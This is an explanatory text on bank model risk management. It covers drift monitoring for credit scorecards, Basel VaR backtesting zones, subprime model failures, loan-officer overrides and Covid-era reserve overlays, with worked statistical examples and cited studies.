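Because defaults take so long to appear, the 2011 text recommended "early warning" metrics, which banks would start measuring shortly after introducing a model. Banks were still to make a full comparison with outcomes. For a loan, an obvious metric is whether the borrower misses a payment in the first three months.

Suppose the bank makes 2,500 loans a quarter, and 1% of borrowers have usually missed a payment that early. The bank then expects 25 borrowers from each quarter's loans to miss one, give or take about 5. By the end of June it knows the figure for every loan made from January to March. If borrowers have become twice as likely to miss payments, the figure will be about 50, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the risk has risen by 30%, the figure will be about 33, and chance alone would produce at least that many in roughly 7% of quarters. So the bank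 can detect a doubling of risk within six months, but needs several quarters to be confident of a 30% rise.

Early arrears are also an imperfect guide to later defaults. Some borrowers miss a first payment because they gave the wrong account number. Others pay on time until they lose their jobs in the eighth month. If the mix of reasons for missed payments changes, analysts should expect a different number of defaults from the same number of missed payments.

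### Comparing predicted and actual defaults

Checking whether a model predicts the right number of defaults is called a calibration test. Say the bank has grown to 10,000 loans a year, with a predicted default rate of 2%. It expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

Suppose 260 borrowers default. That is 60 more than expected, or about 4.3 standard deviations. If the model were correct, such a result would occur less than once in 10,000 years. The extra defaults cost the bank $630,000.

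Borrowers do not default independently, though. They share an economy, and often an employer or a housing market. Statisticians express this as a correlation ρ between any two borrowers' defaults, and the variance for n loans with default probability p becomes

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 14 to 46. This correlation is equivalent to the true default rate varying around 2% from year to year, typically by about 0.4 percentage points. The 260 defaults are then only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, an ordinary bad year. A bank that set its alarm at 230 defaults, expecting a false alarm about once every 50 years, would get one about once every four years.

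Adding more loans hardly helps. With 100,000 loans and 2,600 defaults, the excess would be over 13 standard deviations if defaults were independent, but it is still only about 1.3 with the correlation. The bank needs data from more years, which it can get only by waiting.

Real default rates swing far more than in this example. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used records of millions of US mortgages. Among home-purchase loans, 3.5% of those made in 2004 went into serious default within two years, compared with 11.8% in 2007 and 1.4% in 2015, by year of origination.

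Whether 260 defaults discredit the scorecard therefore depends on what the bank meant by 2%. The figure was too low as a forecast for pricing this year's loans, whatever the cause, but one bad year does not disprove it as a long-run average. Analysts can learn more by looking at where the extra defaults occurred. If they are spread evenly across regions and loan types, a weak economy is probably the cause, but if most are among loans from outside brokers, there is reason to examine the brokers' checks.

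The twelve-month wait for outcomes makes monitoring harder. Loans made during one year reach twelve months during the next, so by the time the bank has the full count of defaults, it has made another 10,000 loans with the same scorecard. It could instead check each month's loans as they reach twelve months, but January's 833 loans should produce about 17 defaults, give or take 4. A 30% increase would add about 5, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

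### Trading losses and the Basel zones

Trading desks can compare a model's forecast with the actual result the next day. Their main risk model estimates value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the desk should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on 1% of trading days. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. To back-test the model, the bank counts exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and compares the count with the expected 2.5.

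The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, set the rules for interpreting the count of exceptions. Its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) puts a model in the green zone if it has up to four exceptions, the yellow zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

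The zones are based on the binomial distribution. If exceptions are independent, a sound model has exactly five in 6.7% of 250-day samples, according to a table in the current Basel standards. The same calculation gives the chances of landing in each zone for a sound model and for one that understates risk so much that exceptions occur twice as often as they should.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Sound model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
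|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

A red result is strong evidence against a model, but the faulty model still gets a green result almost half the time, so green is only weak evidence that a model is accurate. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, in the rulebook of Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), says that a count in the yellow zone "could be consistent with either accurate or inaccurate models". Supervisors encourage a bank with a yellow result to provide more information before they act.

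A longer test would separate the two models better. A supervisor could allow up to 14 exceptions over 1,000 trading days. A sound model would exceed that limit about 8% of the time, and the faulty one would pass only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days are four years, and if markets changed in the fourth year, three years of good results could hide the change. Any monitoring test involves this trade-off, because analysts need many observations to rule out luck and recent ones to detect change.

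The 2011 text recommended looking beyond the number of exceptions. Five exceptions within two weeks suggest that the model has been too slow to respond to more volatile markets, as happened at many banks in March 2020, whereas five spread over a year may be bad luck. The agencies also suggested checking other percentiles, such as the loss a desk should exceed on 5% of days. Analysts then have more data, with 12 or 13 expected exceptions a year instead of 2.5, but they learn less about the extreme losses that concern them most.

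### Subprime mortgages that looked familiar

The subprime study by Rajan and colleagues shows how large a model's errors can become when the same borrower characteristics no longer imply the same risk of default. In a January 2009 version, they fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of them to investors. The model used the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the interest rate and other loan terms. They then applied it to loans made from 2001 to 2006, as sales to investors grew, and counted defaults within two years.

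The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the gap widened. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The error was 14.7 points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 points for 2006. It was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, and from 2003 it was also larger where the lender had not documented the borrower's income and assets. These are the loans for which a loan officer's inquiries would have added the most information. As a check, the researchers used the earliest loans to predict defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000, before lenders' incentives had changed much, and the average error was close to zero.

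Refitting the model with every earlier year's loans cut the error by about 40%, to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 points for 2006, which was still not enough. A real lender could not have done that well, because the refitted model used the eventual outcomes of loans made through 2005. At the start of 2006, a lender would have had complete two-year outcomes only for loans made up to the end of 2003.

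Falling house prices explain part of the failure. But the model was already predicting too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. After the researchers refitted the model and accounted for later changes in prices, about half of the error remained.

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Willen and co-authors, 2008) gives house prices a larger role. It finds that looser lending standards alone cannot explain the surge in foreclosures, and that lenders and investors had enough data to know that a large fall in prices would cause one. On that account, analysts knew how borrowers would respond to a price fall and could have tested for one. They could not have learned about that response by counting defaults while prices were rising.

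Kiefer and Mayock dispute that loan sales were the main cause. They found similar failures after 2008, when the private market for selling such loans had almost disappeared. Their results also show that a model can fail with little change in its inputs. The average credit score of home buyers with new mortgages was 704.8 in 2006 and 704.7 in 2007, yet a model fitted to the 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on the 2007 loans by 37%. For refinanced mortgages, the shortfall was 52%. Even when the researchers gave the model the actual house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates for the following two years, it underpredicted defaults by 12% for home buyers' mortgages and 32% for refinanced ones.

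A random forest, a more flexible machine-learning model, usually did worse, which counts against the idea that a better formula would have solved the problem. Fitting the models to loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the standard statistical model more stable but barely helped the random forest.

The two studies disagree about the cause, but in both of them the model's errors became clear only from defaults. The one earlier clue was in how lenders set interest rates. Rajan and colleagues found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders had come to price loans mostly on the reported numbers, which suggests that they were learning less about borrowers by other means. An analyst could have calculated these percentages every month without waiting for defaults. Credit scores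 might instead have become more informative, but the increase was a good reason to ask lenders what they had stopped checking. Standard & Poor's, which rated securities backed by these mortgages, raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, when the crisis was already under way.

### Recent research on detecting drift

Researchers often call a change in conditions "drift", and recent work on credit models tries either to detect it without outcomes or to make better use of several imperfect signals. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), from American Express, describes a method for very large datasets whose true outcomes are not yet available. The method adapts statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment, and aims to limit false alarms when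 analysts repeat the test periodically. This can make checks on inputs and predictions faster and more reliable. But no method that works without outcomes can detect a change that leaves no trace in the applications, such as the employers' closing.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compared later years of lending data with 2015, using the stability index with a threshold of 0.25 and three other tests to distinguish changes in borrowers' characteristics from changes in the default rate. Combining tests is sensible, but those that measure only borrowers' characteristics can all miss changes in the default rate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

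*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) argues that no single measure is enough, because a model whose default predictions have become inaccurate can still rank applicants well. Its protocol therefore combines several diagnostics for managers who must decide what to do with a model in use. The diagnostics are fixed in advance, which stops people from choosing whichever test gives the answer they want. The protocol also treats a recorded default as only a stand-in for credit risk. If a bank changes its rules on when a late loan counts as a default, the model's measured accuracy can change even though borrowers behave as before.

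### Setting an alarm level

Under the 2011 text, banks were expected to set targets for accuracy, limits on acceptable errors and procedures for responding when a model exceeds those limits. Neither that text nor the 2026 text gives numbers. Many of the customary levels come from statistical convention or from Lewis's textbook. A bank can set better levels by working out what each kind of error would cost.

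Take the 1,000 borrowers a year who score between 600 and 640. If the scorecard is right, 35 of them default and the bank earns $132,500 on the group. If the odds of repayment have halved, 67 default and the bank loses $203,500. Suppose early arrears rise and the bank considers lifting its cutoff to 640 while it investigates. For each quarter that it does so, it gives up about $33,000 if the alarm is false and avoids a loss of about $51,000 if the alarm is true. It should lift the cutoff as soon as it thinks the chance of a real change is above

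33 / (33 + 51) = 39%

That is much weaker evidence than the 95% confidence that analysts usually look for before calling a model wrong. The calculation leaves out customers who leave permanently for another bank, which would raise the figure, and the chance that conditions are still getting worse, which would lower it.

Rebuilding the scorecard is slower and harder to undo, so the bank should have stronger evidence before doing it. The 2011 text recommended that a bank test the old and new versions of an adjusted model side by side against actual outcomes. If the new version does no better, the bank should make further changes before switching to it. That comparison takes another year for the scorecard. Until then, the bank has to rely on the higher cutoff and on loan officers who examine doubtful applications themselves.

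## When staff override the model

A loan officer overrides the scorecard by approving an applicant who scores below the cutoff or declining one who scores above it. The officer may know something important that the scorecard leaves out, or may be chasing a sales target or favoring a friend. The decision looks much the same on file in each case, so the bank has to judge it by the officer's stated reason and how the loan later performs.

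### Why supervisors wanted a record

The 2011 guidance, whose text the FDIC also adopted, defined an override as any case in which a model's users ignored, altered or reversed its output based on their expert judgment. The agencies expected overrides with virtually every model. They took them as a sign that a model has limitations or is not working as intended, so they told banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons and track how the overridden cases turned out. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve its results, the model probably needs revising or rebuilding.

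If officers keep approving applicants who score 570 but have paid the same landlord on time for ten years, and these borrowers nearly always repay, the developers should consider adding rent payments to the scorecard. Officers also learn things that are hard to turn into points, such as a son's promise to help with the payments. For information like this, the bank may do better to keep the overrides than to rebuild the model.

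A high override rate is also weaker evidence against a model than the guidance implied. If a scorecard correctly predicts that 8% of a group of applicants would default and rejects the whole group, an officer with perfect foresight would still override it for the 92% who would repay.

The 2026 guidance does not use the word "override". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still mention documentation as a way to track exceptions. They also recommend checking expert judgment against outcomes, but only where a model's design relies heavily on it. That is different from an officer deciding to go against a model. The 1997 credit scoring bulletin, which the OCC withdrew at the same time, covered overrides in much more detail. Examiners therefore no longer have a passage in the model risk guidance that calls for override records, while EU law still requires many banks to analyze their overrides.

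Banks can continue to keep these records, and they have a legal reason to do so. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics, so a bank that approves some people below its cutoff and declines others with the same score may have to explain why.

### Types and rates of overrides

In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule managers have set, such as declining anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years. An informational override relies on facts the scorecard does not use, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override comes from what the OCC called "gut feeling". Banks were to report overrides by reason and measure how well each kind performed.

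The OCC also separated overrides by direction. A low-side override approves an applicant below the cutoff, and a high-side override declines one above it. Of the imaginary bank's 10,000 applicants, 6,000 reach the cutoff of 600 and 4,000 do not. If officers approve 300 of the 4,000 and decline 240 of the 6,000, then

low-side override rate = 300 / 4,000 = 7.5%

high-side override rate = 240 / 6,000 = 4%

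Lenders used various definitions, and the choice makes a large difference. As a share of all applicants, the 300 approvals come to only 3%.

Some banks used a cutoff band instead of a single cutoff. In the OCC's example, an analyst reviews every applicant who scores between 190 and 210, and the bank counts only approvals below 190 and refusals above 210 as overrides. The override report therefore omits the analyst's decisions within the band, where judgment matters most. The OCC called this practice inappropriate and recommended using 210 as the cutoff for override analysis.

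The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates but gave no figure, because a reasonable rate depends on the product and on how the bank uses the model. It accepted that overrides might rise temporarily when a bank moved from human judgment to automated scoring, but wanted banks to phase out any overrides they could not show were effective. *Question & Answer*, on the trade site BankersOnline, reported a rumor that OCC examiners looked for possible discrimination once a lender overrode more than 10% of scores, although the examination procedures contained no such limit.

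The 1997 bulletin treated discrimination as a major concern. If officers had approved white applicants below the cutoff, examiners might look for black applicants with similar scores whom the bank had turned down, and check whether those applicants were as well qualified. Examiners could make the same comparison when officers had refused applicants above the cutoff. A bank could prepare for such a review by setting out who may override a score and in what circumstances.

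### How much 300 loans can prove

Suppose the 300 borrowers whom officers approved below the cutoff had an average predicted default rate of 8%, which corresponds to a score of about 568. The scorecard predicts 24 defaults, and a year later the bank has had 15. The standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 4.7

so the result is (24 − 15) / 4.7 = 1.9 standard deviations better than predicted.

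If the officers had no skill and the scorecard was right, they would have 15 or fewer defaults in 300 overrides about 3% of the time. But a 95% confidence interval for the true default rate runs from about 3% to 8%, so the data fit anything from excellent judgment to almost none. Managers also tend to notice the best results. If a bank has 20 branches with 300 overrides each, and none of the officers has any skill, there is a 45% chance that at least one branch will have 15 defaults or fewer.

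Correlation between borrowers' defaults weakens the evidence further. Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation to 5.4 and cuts the result to 1.7 standard deviations. If defaults are independent and the loans the officers choose really default at 5%, the bank would need about 570 of these loans for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 300 a year, it would take nearly two years to make the loans and another year to see how the last of them turned out.

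The bank can also lose money even when fewer loans default than the scorecard predicted. If it earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default, it would lose $102,000 on the 300 loans with 24 defaults and $7,500 with 15. Fifteen defaults is a rate of 5%, slightly above the break-even rate of 4.8%.

Sorting the loans by the reason for the override can help. Suppose 200 of the overrides were informational and had 6 defaults, while 100 were intuitive and had 9. The bank made $37,000 on the informational overrides and lost $44,500 on the intuitive ones. These groups are so small that luck could account for much of the difference, but the bank has good reason to ask officers to support their overrides with more than intuition.

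### The applicants who leave no outcome

The comparison with 24 predicted defaults cannot separate the officers' skill from the scorecard's errors. The scorecard may overstate the risk of applicants who score around 568, in which case 300 of them picked at random could also have had 15 defaults. To find out, the bank would need to know how many of the similar applicants the officers turned down would have defaulted, but it has no outcomes for them because they never got loans.

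High-side overrides are harder still to judge because the bank turns these applicants down and never learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose the scorecard predicted a default rate of 2% for the 240 applicants whom officers declined above the cutoff. If the scorecard was right, the officers gave up about $70,000 in profit. If 10% of these applicants would have defaulted, the officers saved the bank $132,000.

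The missing outcomes can also distort the next scorecard. If developers include the 300 low-side loans in their data without adjusting for how officers chose them, they will conclude that applicants who score around 568 default at 5%. The bank might then lower its cutoff and approve all such applicants automatically. If the officers' judgment explains the low default rate, the new borrowers will default at 8%, and the bank will lose an average of $340 on each loan.

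BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes high-volume creditors that collected the missing repayment data by approving every applicant for a brief period, with low credit limits for those they would normally have refused. If the imaginary bank lent to 300 randomly chosen applicants with a predicted default rate of 8%, it could expect to lose $102,000. Even then, the difference between 24 defaults in this group and 15 in the officers' group would be only 1.5 standard deviations. Smaller loans would reduce the loss, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

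Testing refusals is cheaper, because those loans should make money if the scorecard is right. The bank could approve a random half of the 240 applicants whom officers wanted to decline, apart from any they suspected of fraud. Among 120 borrowers, the scorecard's predicted default rate of 2% would mean two or three defaults, while a rate of 10% would mean 12. One year's results would usually show which rate was closer to the truth.

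### Overrides that serve a sales target

Lenders often pay loan officers by the number or value of the loans they make. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a lender moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers gained more influence over approvals. Originations rose 31%, the average loan grew 15%, and the default rate rose 28%.

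The same changes in approvals and defaults would give the imaginary bank 1,860 more loans and 81 more defaults, assuming loan sizes stayed the same. The extra loans would default at 4.4%, just under the break-even rate, and earn about $77,000 before commissions. So paying for volume need not be ruinous in an ordinary year, but it leaves very little margin if conditions worsen.

Officers can also get around a scorecard without overriding it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a bank whose ratings used only hard information, which is in principle objective and verifiable. Officers whose pay depended on volume manipulated the ratings. The manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did it more toward the end of the year. It lowered the bank's return on equity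 by 1.5 percentage points.

An earlier working paper by Berg and colleagues shows that when an application fell short of the cutoff, loan officers entered it again, sometimes repeatedly, until it passed. There were extra attempts around the cutoff, and also when the bank moved it. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, so the officers were not just correcting typing errors.

At the imaginary bank, an officer might enter a monthly income of $3,000, see a score of 590, change the income to $3,300 and get 605. The change would not appear in the override report, because the final score is above the cutoff. A bank that strictly limits overrides without watching the inputs may encourage this. It can guard against this by saving every version of an application and comparing default rates by the number of attempts.

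### Overrides that add information

Two studies of lenders that use machine-learning models best show when discretion helps, although neither studied banks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a field experiment with 428 trade creditors, which are suppliers that let business customers pay later. Credit2B, a credit information company, gave them a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. In November 2018 the researchers gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, an on-screen slider for adjusting the recommended line to reflect their expertise and private information.

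Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the other suppliers, and fewer of their bills were likely to go to collection agencies. Nearly all the benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media.

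Discretion made payment worse among customers for whom many suppliers were competing. Suppliers with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. That could make sense for a supplier with a good profit margin on its goods, but a bank earns only interest and fees, so it has less to gain from a borrower who pays late.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of overridden loans with other loans. But two months is short, and late payment is much less serious than default. The system did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. Even before the experiment, the average credit balance differed from the recommended line by 62%, so the results compare more discretion with less and do not show how the model would have performed alone.

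Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied about 18,500 loans that a Chinese online lender made to small businesses in 2024. A model recommended whether to approve each application and on what terms, and a loan officer made the final decision after an interview of about 30 minutes. The model had recommended denying 60.9% of the loans that officers approved. This figure is a share of approved loans, not a low-side override rate as the OCC defined it, which would require the number of applicants the model rejected.

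On average, officers' decisions earned less than the model's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the loan amount. The median difference was close to zero, and officers did better in 52% of cases, but a minority of loans went very badly and pulled down the average. With the most extreme 1% at each end capped, the worst decisions cost 27% of the loan and the best gained 11%.

The researchers then looked at when officers added or lost value. The figures below show how much the officers' contribution differed from their contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

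| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|
| Borrower's family offered support | +0.86 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.52 |
| Half hour before dinner | −0.37 |
| Last working hour on Friday | −0.63 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower from the same hometown | −1.05 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.39 |

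Officers did better when they had information the model lacked, especially when they overrode a denial. They did worse when they were tired, under pressure to approve loans, or connected to the borrower. They also did worse on complicated cases, where people might expect human judgment to be needed most. These are correlations, but a bank could use them to decide which overrides a second person should check.

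In July 2024 the lender began to give the default rate of officers' past loans as much weight in their evaluations as the number of loans they approved. Hometown ties and Friday afternoons then stopped having a clear effect, while officers' private information became more valuable. Pressure from colleagues remained harmful, and tiredness became more harmful, perhaps because officers were putting more effort into each decision.

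The estimate of the officers' overall contribution is less reliable. Nobody knows what would have happened under the model's recommendations, so Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers, including those the model would have refused, would have repaid in the same proportions on the model's terms. Their figures therefore do not show whether an override was better than making no loan, which is what a bank most needs to know about low-side overrides. They also had no data on the applicants whom officers declined.

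Studies of other kinds of lending give more reason for caution. *Credit Ratings and Bank Monitoring Ability* (2013) used corporate credit ratings from two large Swedish banks. Its results suggest that loan officers put too much weight on their private information, and that the banks could assess risk better by combining their own ratings with a public credit bureau's. If the officers had weighed both kinds of information well, combining the ratings would have added little. This evidence concerns whole ratings, so it does not show how individual overrides performed.

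*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, studies a top-ten auto lender that introduced automated underwriting. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the automated system outperformed the human underwriters, who underpriced loans to win business and handled complex applications poorly. However, the paper compares human underwriters with an automated system, while a bank that allows overrides uses both together. Officers who would do worse than a model on their own can still improve its decisions if they intervene only where they know more.

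### Overrides that serve a bias

Lawmakers and banks sometimes rely on human reviewers to catch a model that discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "generic" AI model that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "fair" model that did not.

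For the lending task, the researchers had first recruited members of the public as applicants. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. The bankers later chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had returned. This gave them a reason to choose well, though the sums were only a few euros.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, Germans tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians tended to say they preferred Italian ones. Some participants overrode the fair model in line with such preferences. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when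 to override. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for people who are warned and can then decide as they please. A bank can do more, for example by requiring a written reason for each override and comparing approvals across groups, as OCC examiners used to do.

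How a bank asks its staff to use a model may matter as well. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI model's recommendations critically. The officers were making real lending decisions, which strengthens the evidence. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that encouragement works where a warning fails, but a bank could test this on its own staff at little cost.

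### Overrides when conditions change

Staff can hear that an employer has closed long before the closure shows up in defaults, so overrides should be most useful when conditions change. But none of these studies follows a lender's overrides through a change in how borrowers behave, and such a study may not exist.

The Chinese lender comes closest. From 2021 to mid-2023, it left every decision to its model and charged risky borrowers more to offset the risk. Regulators then capped interest rates, and the model rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow as planned, so the lender hired new loan officers to make the final decisions. Human judgment replaced a model that no longer suited its conditions, but the study has no figures from before the change. The cap was also public, so nobody had to detect it. And since the lender wanted more approvals, the many overridden denials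 may reflect its sales goals as much as the officers' insight.

In the scorecard example, overrides could benefit the bank but would also cause a problem for its other checks. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants a year who score between 600 and 640 worked for the local employers that closed. Nearly 20% of those 200 would default, while the other 800 would still default at the predicted rate of 3.5%. If the bank lends to all 1,000, it has 67 defaults instead of the predicted 35, and a year later its back-test shows that the scorecard has failed.

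Now suppose the loan officers know about the closures and decline all 200, saving the bank about $310,000. The remaining 800 borrowers have 28 defaults, exactly as predicted, so the scorecard passes its back-test although it is badly wrong for a fifth of the applicants in that range. Officers at a branch in the next town may keep lending to people from the same employers, either because they have not heard about the closures or because they earn a commission on every loan.

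The evidence that the scorecard has failed is in the override log, where the high-side override rate for these scores has jumped to 20%. Monitoring staff could see the jump within weeks. A false rumor would produce the same jump, but if officers have recorded "employer closed" as their reason, the staff can check that reason with a phone call.

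## Judgmental adjustments to model output in the Covid-19 pandemic

An override changes the decision on one applicant. If managers think a model is wrong about a whole portfolio, they can change the model's total for that portfolio, which bankers call an adjustment or overlay. In early 2020, banks in many countries had to make these adjustments within weeks because the usual relationship between unemployment and loan defaults no longer held.

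Most of these adjustments concerned loan-loss reserves, the amounts banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad. Adding to a reserve reduces a bank's profit, and releasing part of it raises profit. Since 2018 the international accounting standard IFRS 9 has required banks to reserve for losses they expect, not only for those already evident. Most large and mid-sized US banks adopted a similar standard, known as CECL, on January 1, 2020. *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021) explains that policymakers had concluded that reserves rose too late in the business cycle under the old method.

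### How a bank adjusts its reserves

Suppose the imaginary bank has 6,000 personal loans and loses $10,000 on each default. In a normal year it expects 2% of the loans, or 120, to default, and it reserves $1.2 million. Its analysts also feed an economic forecast into a second model, which raises the predicted default rate by half a percentage point for every point that unemployment rises. In spring 2020 they forecast a rise in unemployment from 4% to 14%. The model predicts a default rate of 7%, or 420 defaults, which would require a reserve of $4.2 million.

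The bank's credit risk staff doubt this figure because the government is replacing lost wages and the bank is letting borrowers postpone payments. They estimate that this support will prevent half of the 300 extra defaults, and propose cutting the reserve by $1.5 million, to $2.7 million. They could instead have lowered the unemployment forecast before running the model. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, uses the term "overlay" only for the first method and calls the second an "in-model adjustment".

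Staff can also size an adjustment by sector. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asks banks' auditors each year how the banks set reserves. Its letter to banks' finance chiefs, *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting* (Saporta, 2021), described two approaches. Some banks lowered the ratings of every borrower in a vulnerable sector. Others reviewed a sample of loans and applied the results to similar ones. Suppose the imaginary bank has 600 borrowers in hotels and restaurants. If staff read 60 of their files and judge that 10% of the 600 will default, instead of the 4.5% assumed for all borrowers, they add 33 defaults, or $330,000.

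People outside the risk department should then question the estimate, including finance staff, who answer for the accounts, and lending staff, who know the customers. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) found that these departments had little or no part in the process at 44% of the banks it covered. At those banks, the risk department took the initiative, few people checked its work, and the banks described no clear division of tasks.

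The 2011 guidance, which the FDIC also adopted, called for adjustments made during a model's development to be systematic and well documented. A footnote added that any adjustment in published accounts must follow accounting principles, which limits how much a bank can increase its reserves out of caution. S&P Global notes that the Bank of England has since told banks to justify adjustments and record them clearly.

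Banks should remove an adjustment when its cause ends. A fixed expiry date is easier to enforce, but in spring 2020 nobody knew when governments would withdraw support. The PRA worried most that banks would remove adjustments too early. Saporta wanted banks to identify which adjustments corrected for temporary distortions in the data and which for lasting faults in the models, but found that few had done so.

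### The 2011 warning about conservatism

Adding to a reserve looks prudent, and the 2011 guidance accepted "informed conservatism" as a way to deal with a model's uncertainty. But it also warned that an adjustment may look cautious without being so, for example when a bank picks an extreme point on a distribution that was wrong to begin with.

If a bank reserves for an unusually high number of defaults but calculates that number as if borrowers defaulted independently, defaults will exceed that number far more often than the bank expects.

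The agencies also pointed out that a conservative assumption may not stay conservative, and that people who believe a model's output is padded may start to discount it. They expected banks to define and measure the conservatism they claimed and, above all, not to use an adjustment as "an excuse to avoid improving models".

The 2026 guidance has none of these warnings. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention overlays once, writing that an overlay, adjustment or redevelopment may be warranted when a model no longer performs as expected. An overlay is the quickest and cheapest of the three, so a bank in a hurry will usually choose it, and the guidance no longer discourages the bank from relying on the overlay alone.

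### Why the models misjudged defaults

Loan losses normally rise with unemployment because people who lose their wages often stop paying their debts. In April 2020 US unemployment reached 14.7%, the highest rate since the Great Depression, according to the trade magazine CU Management. But governments replaced much of the lost income, so many people without work could still pay. Lenders also let borrowers defer payments, so many who could not pay did not count as late.

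The relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed, as it did when the local employers closed, but in the opposite direction, so a model fitted to earlier recessions predicted far too many defaults. In November 2020, Levy and Daly (2020) wrote in the American Bankers Association's journal that economic relationships were not following their historical patterns, and that even highly sophisticated loss models often needed significant adjustment.

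A year later, some models erred the other way, producing reserves that Saporta called "implausibly low". Economic forecasts had improved, and government support had kept missed payments and credit card borrowing unusually low, so borrowers looked safer than they might be without that support. If the imaginary bank's model predicted 75 defaults in mid-2021 and the staff thought 120 was more realistic, they would add $450,000 to the reserve, after cutting it by $1.5 million the year before.

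### How banks noticed

The Bank of England surveyed banks about machine learning in August 2020. Around 35%, or about nine of the 26 banks in the results, reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The sample is small, but the 26 banks held around 88% of UK bank assets.

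The survey did not measure how much worse the models had become or how important they were to the banks. It also came five months after the first lockdown, before most credit models could have had a full year of outcomes. Banks that had not yet noticed a problem would have reported no effect, so the true share may have been higher.

Saporta found that formal monitoring had picked up some deterioration in UK banks' reserve models in 2020 but not its full scale, partly because back-tests have to wait for defaults. Managers increasingly relied on their own judgment of whether the output was plausible. Staff could have checked the models more quickly by comparing the new economic forecasts with the range of conditions in the data used to build each one. The scorecard's reviewers did something similar when they recorded that nobody had tested the scorecard with unemployment above 6%. Saporta knew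 of only one bank that had done such an analysis to find out which models had passed their "breaking point".

The adjustments received less scrutiny than an ordinary model would have. Banks calculated them using hastily assembled data and models that were outside normal controls, including independent validation. Some postponed independent reviews so that the specialists who would have done them could work on adjustments. Saporta (2022) reported in a second letter, *Thematic feedback from the 2021/2022 round of written auditor reporting*, that several banks had skipped planned validation or monitoring during the pandemic. Some had a good reason, such as having no payment records for customers on support schemes, but it was generally unclear whether anyone was tracking the omissions.

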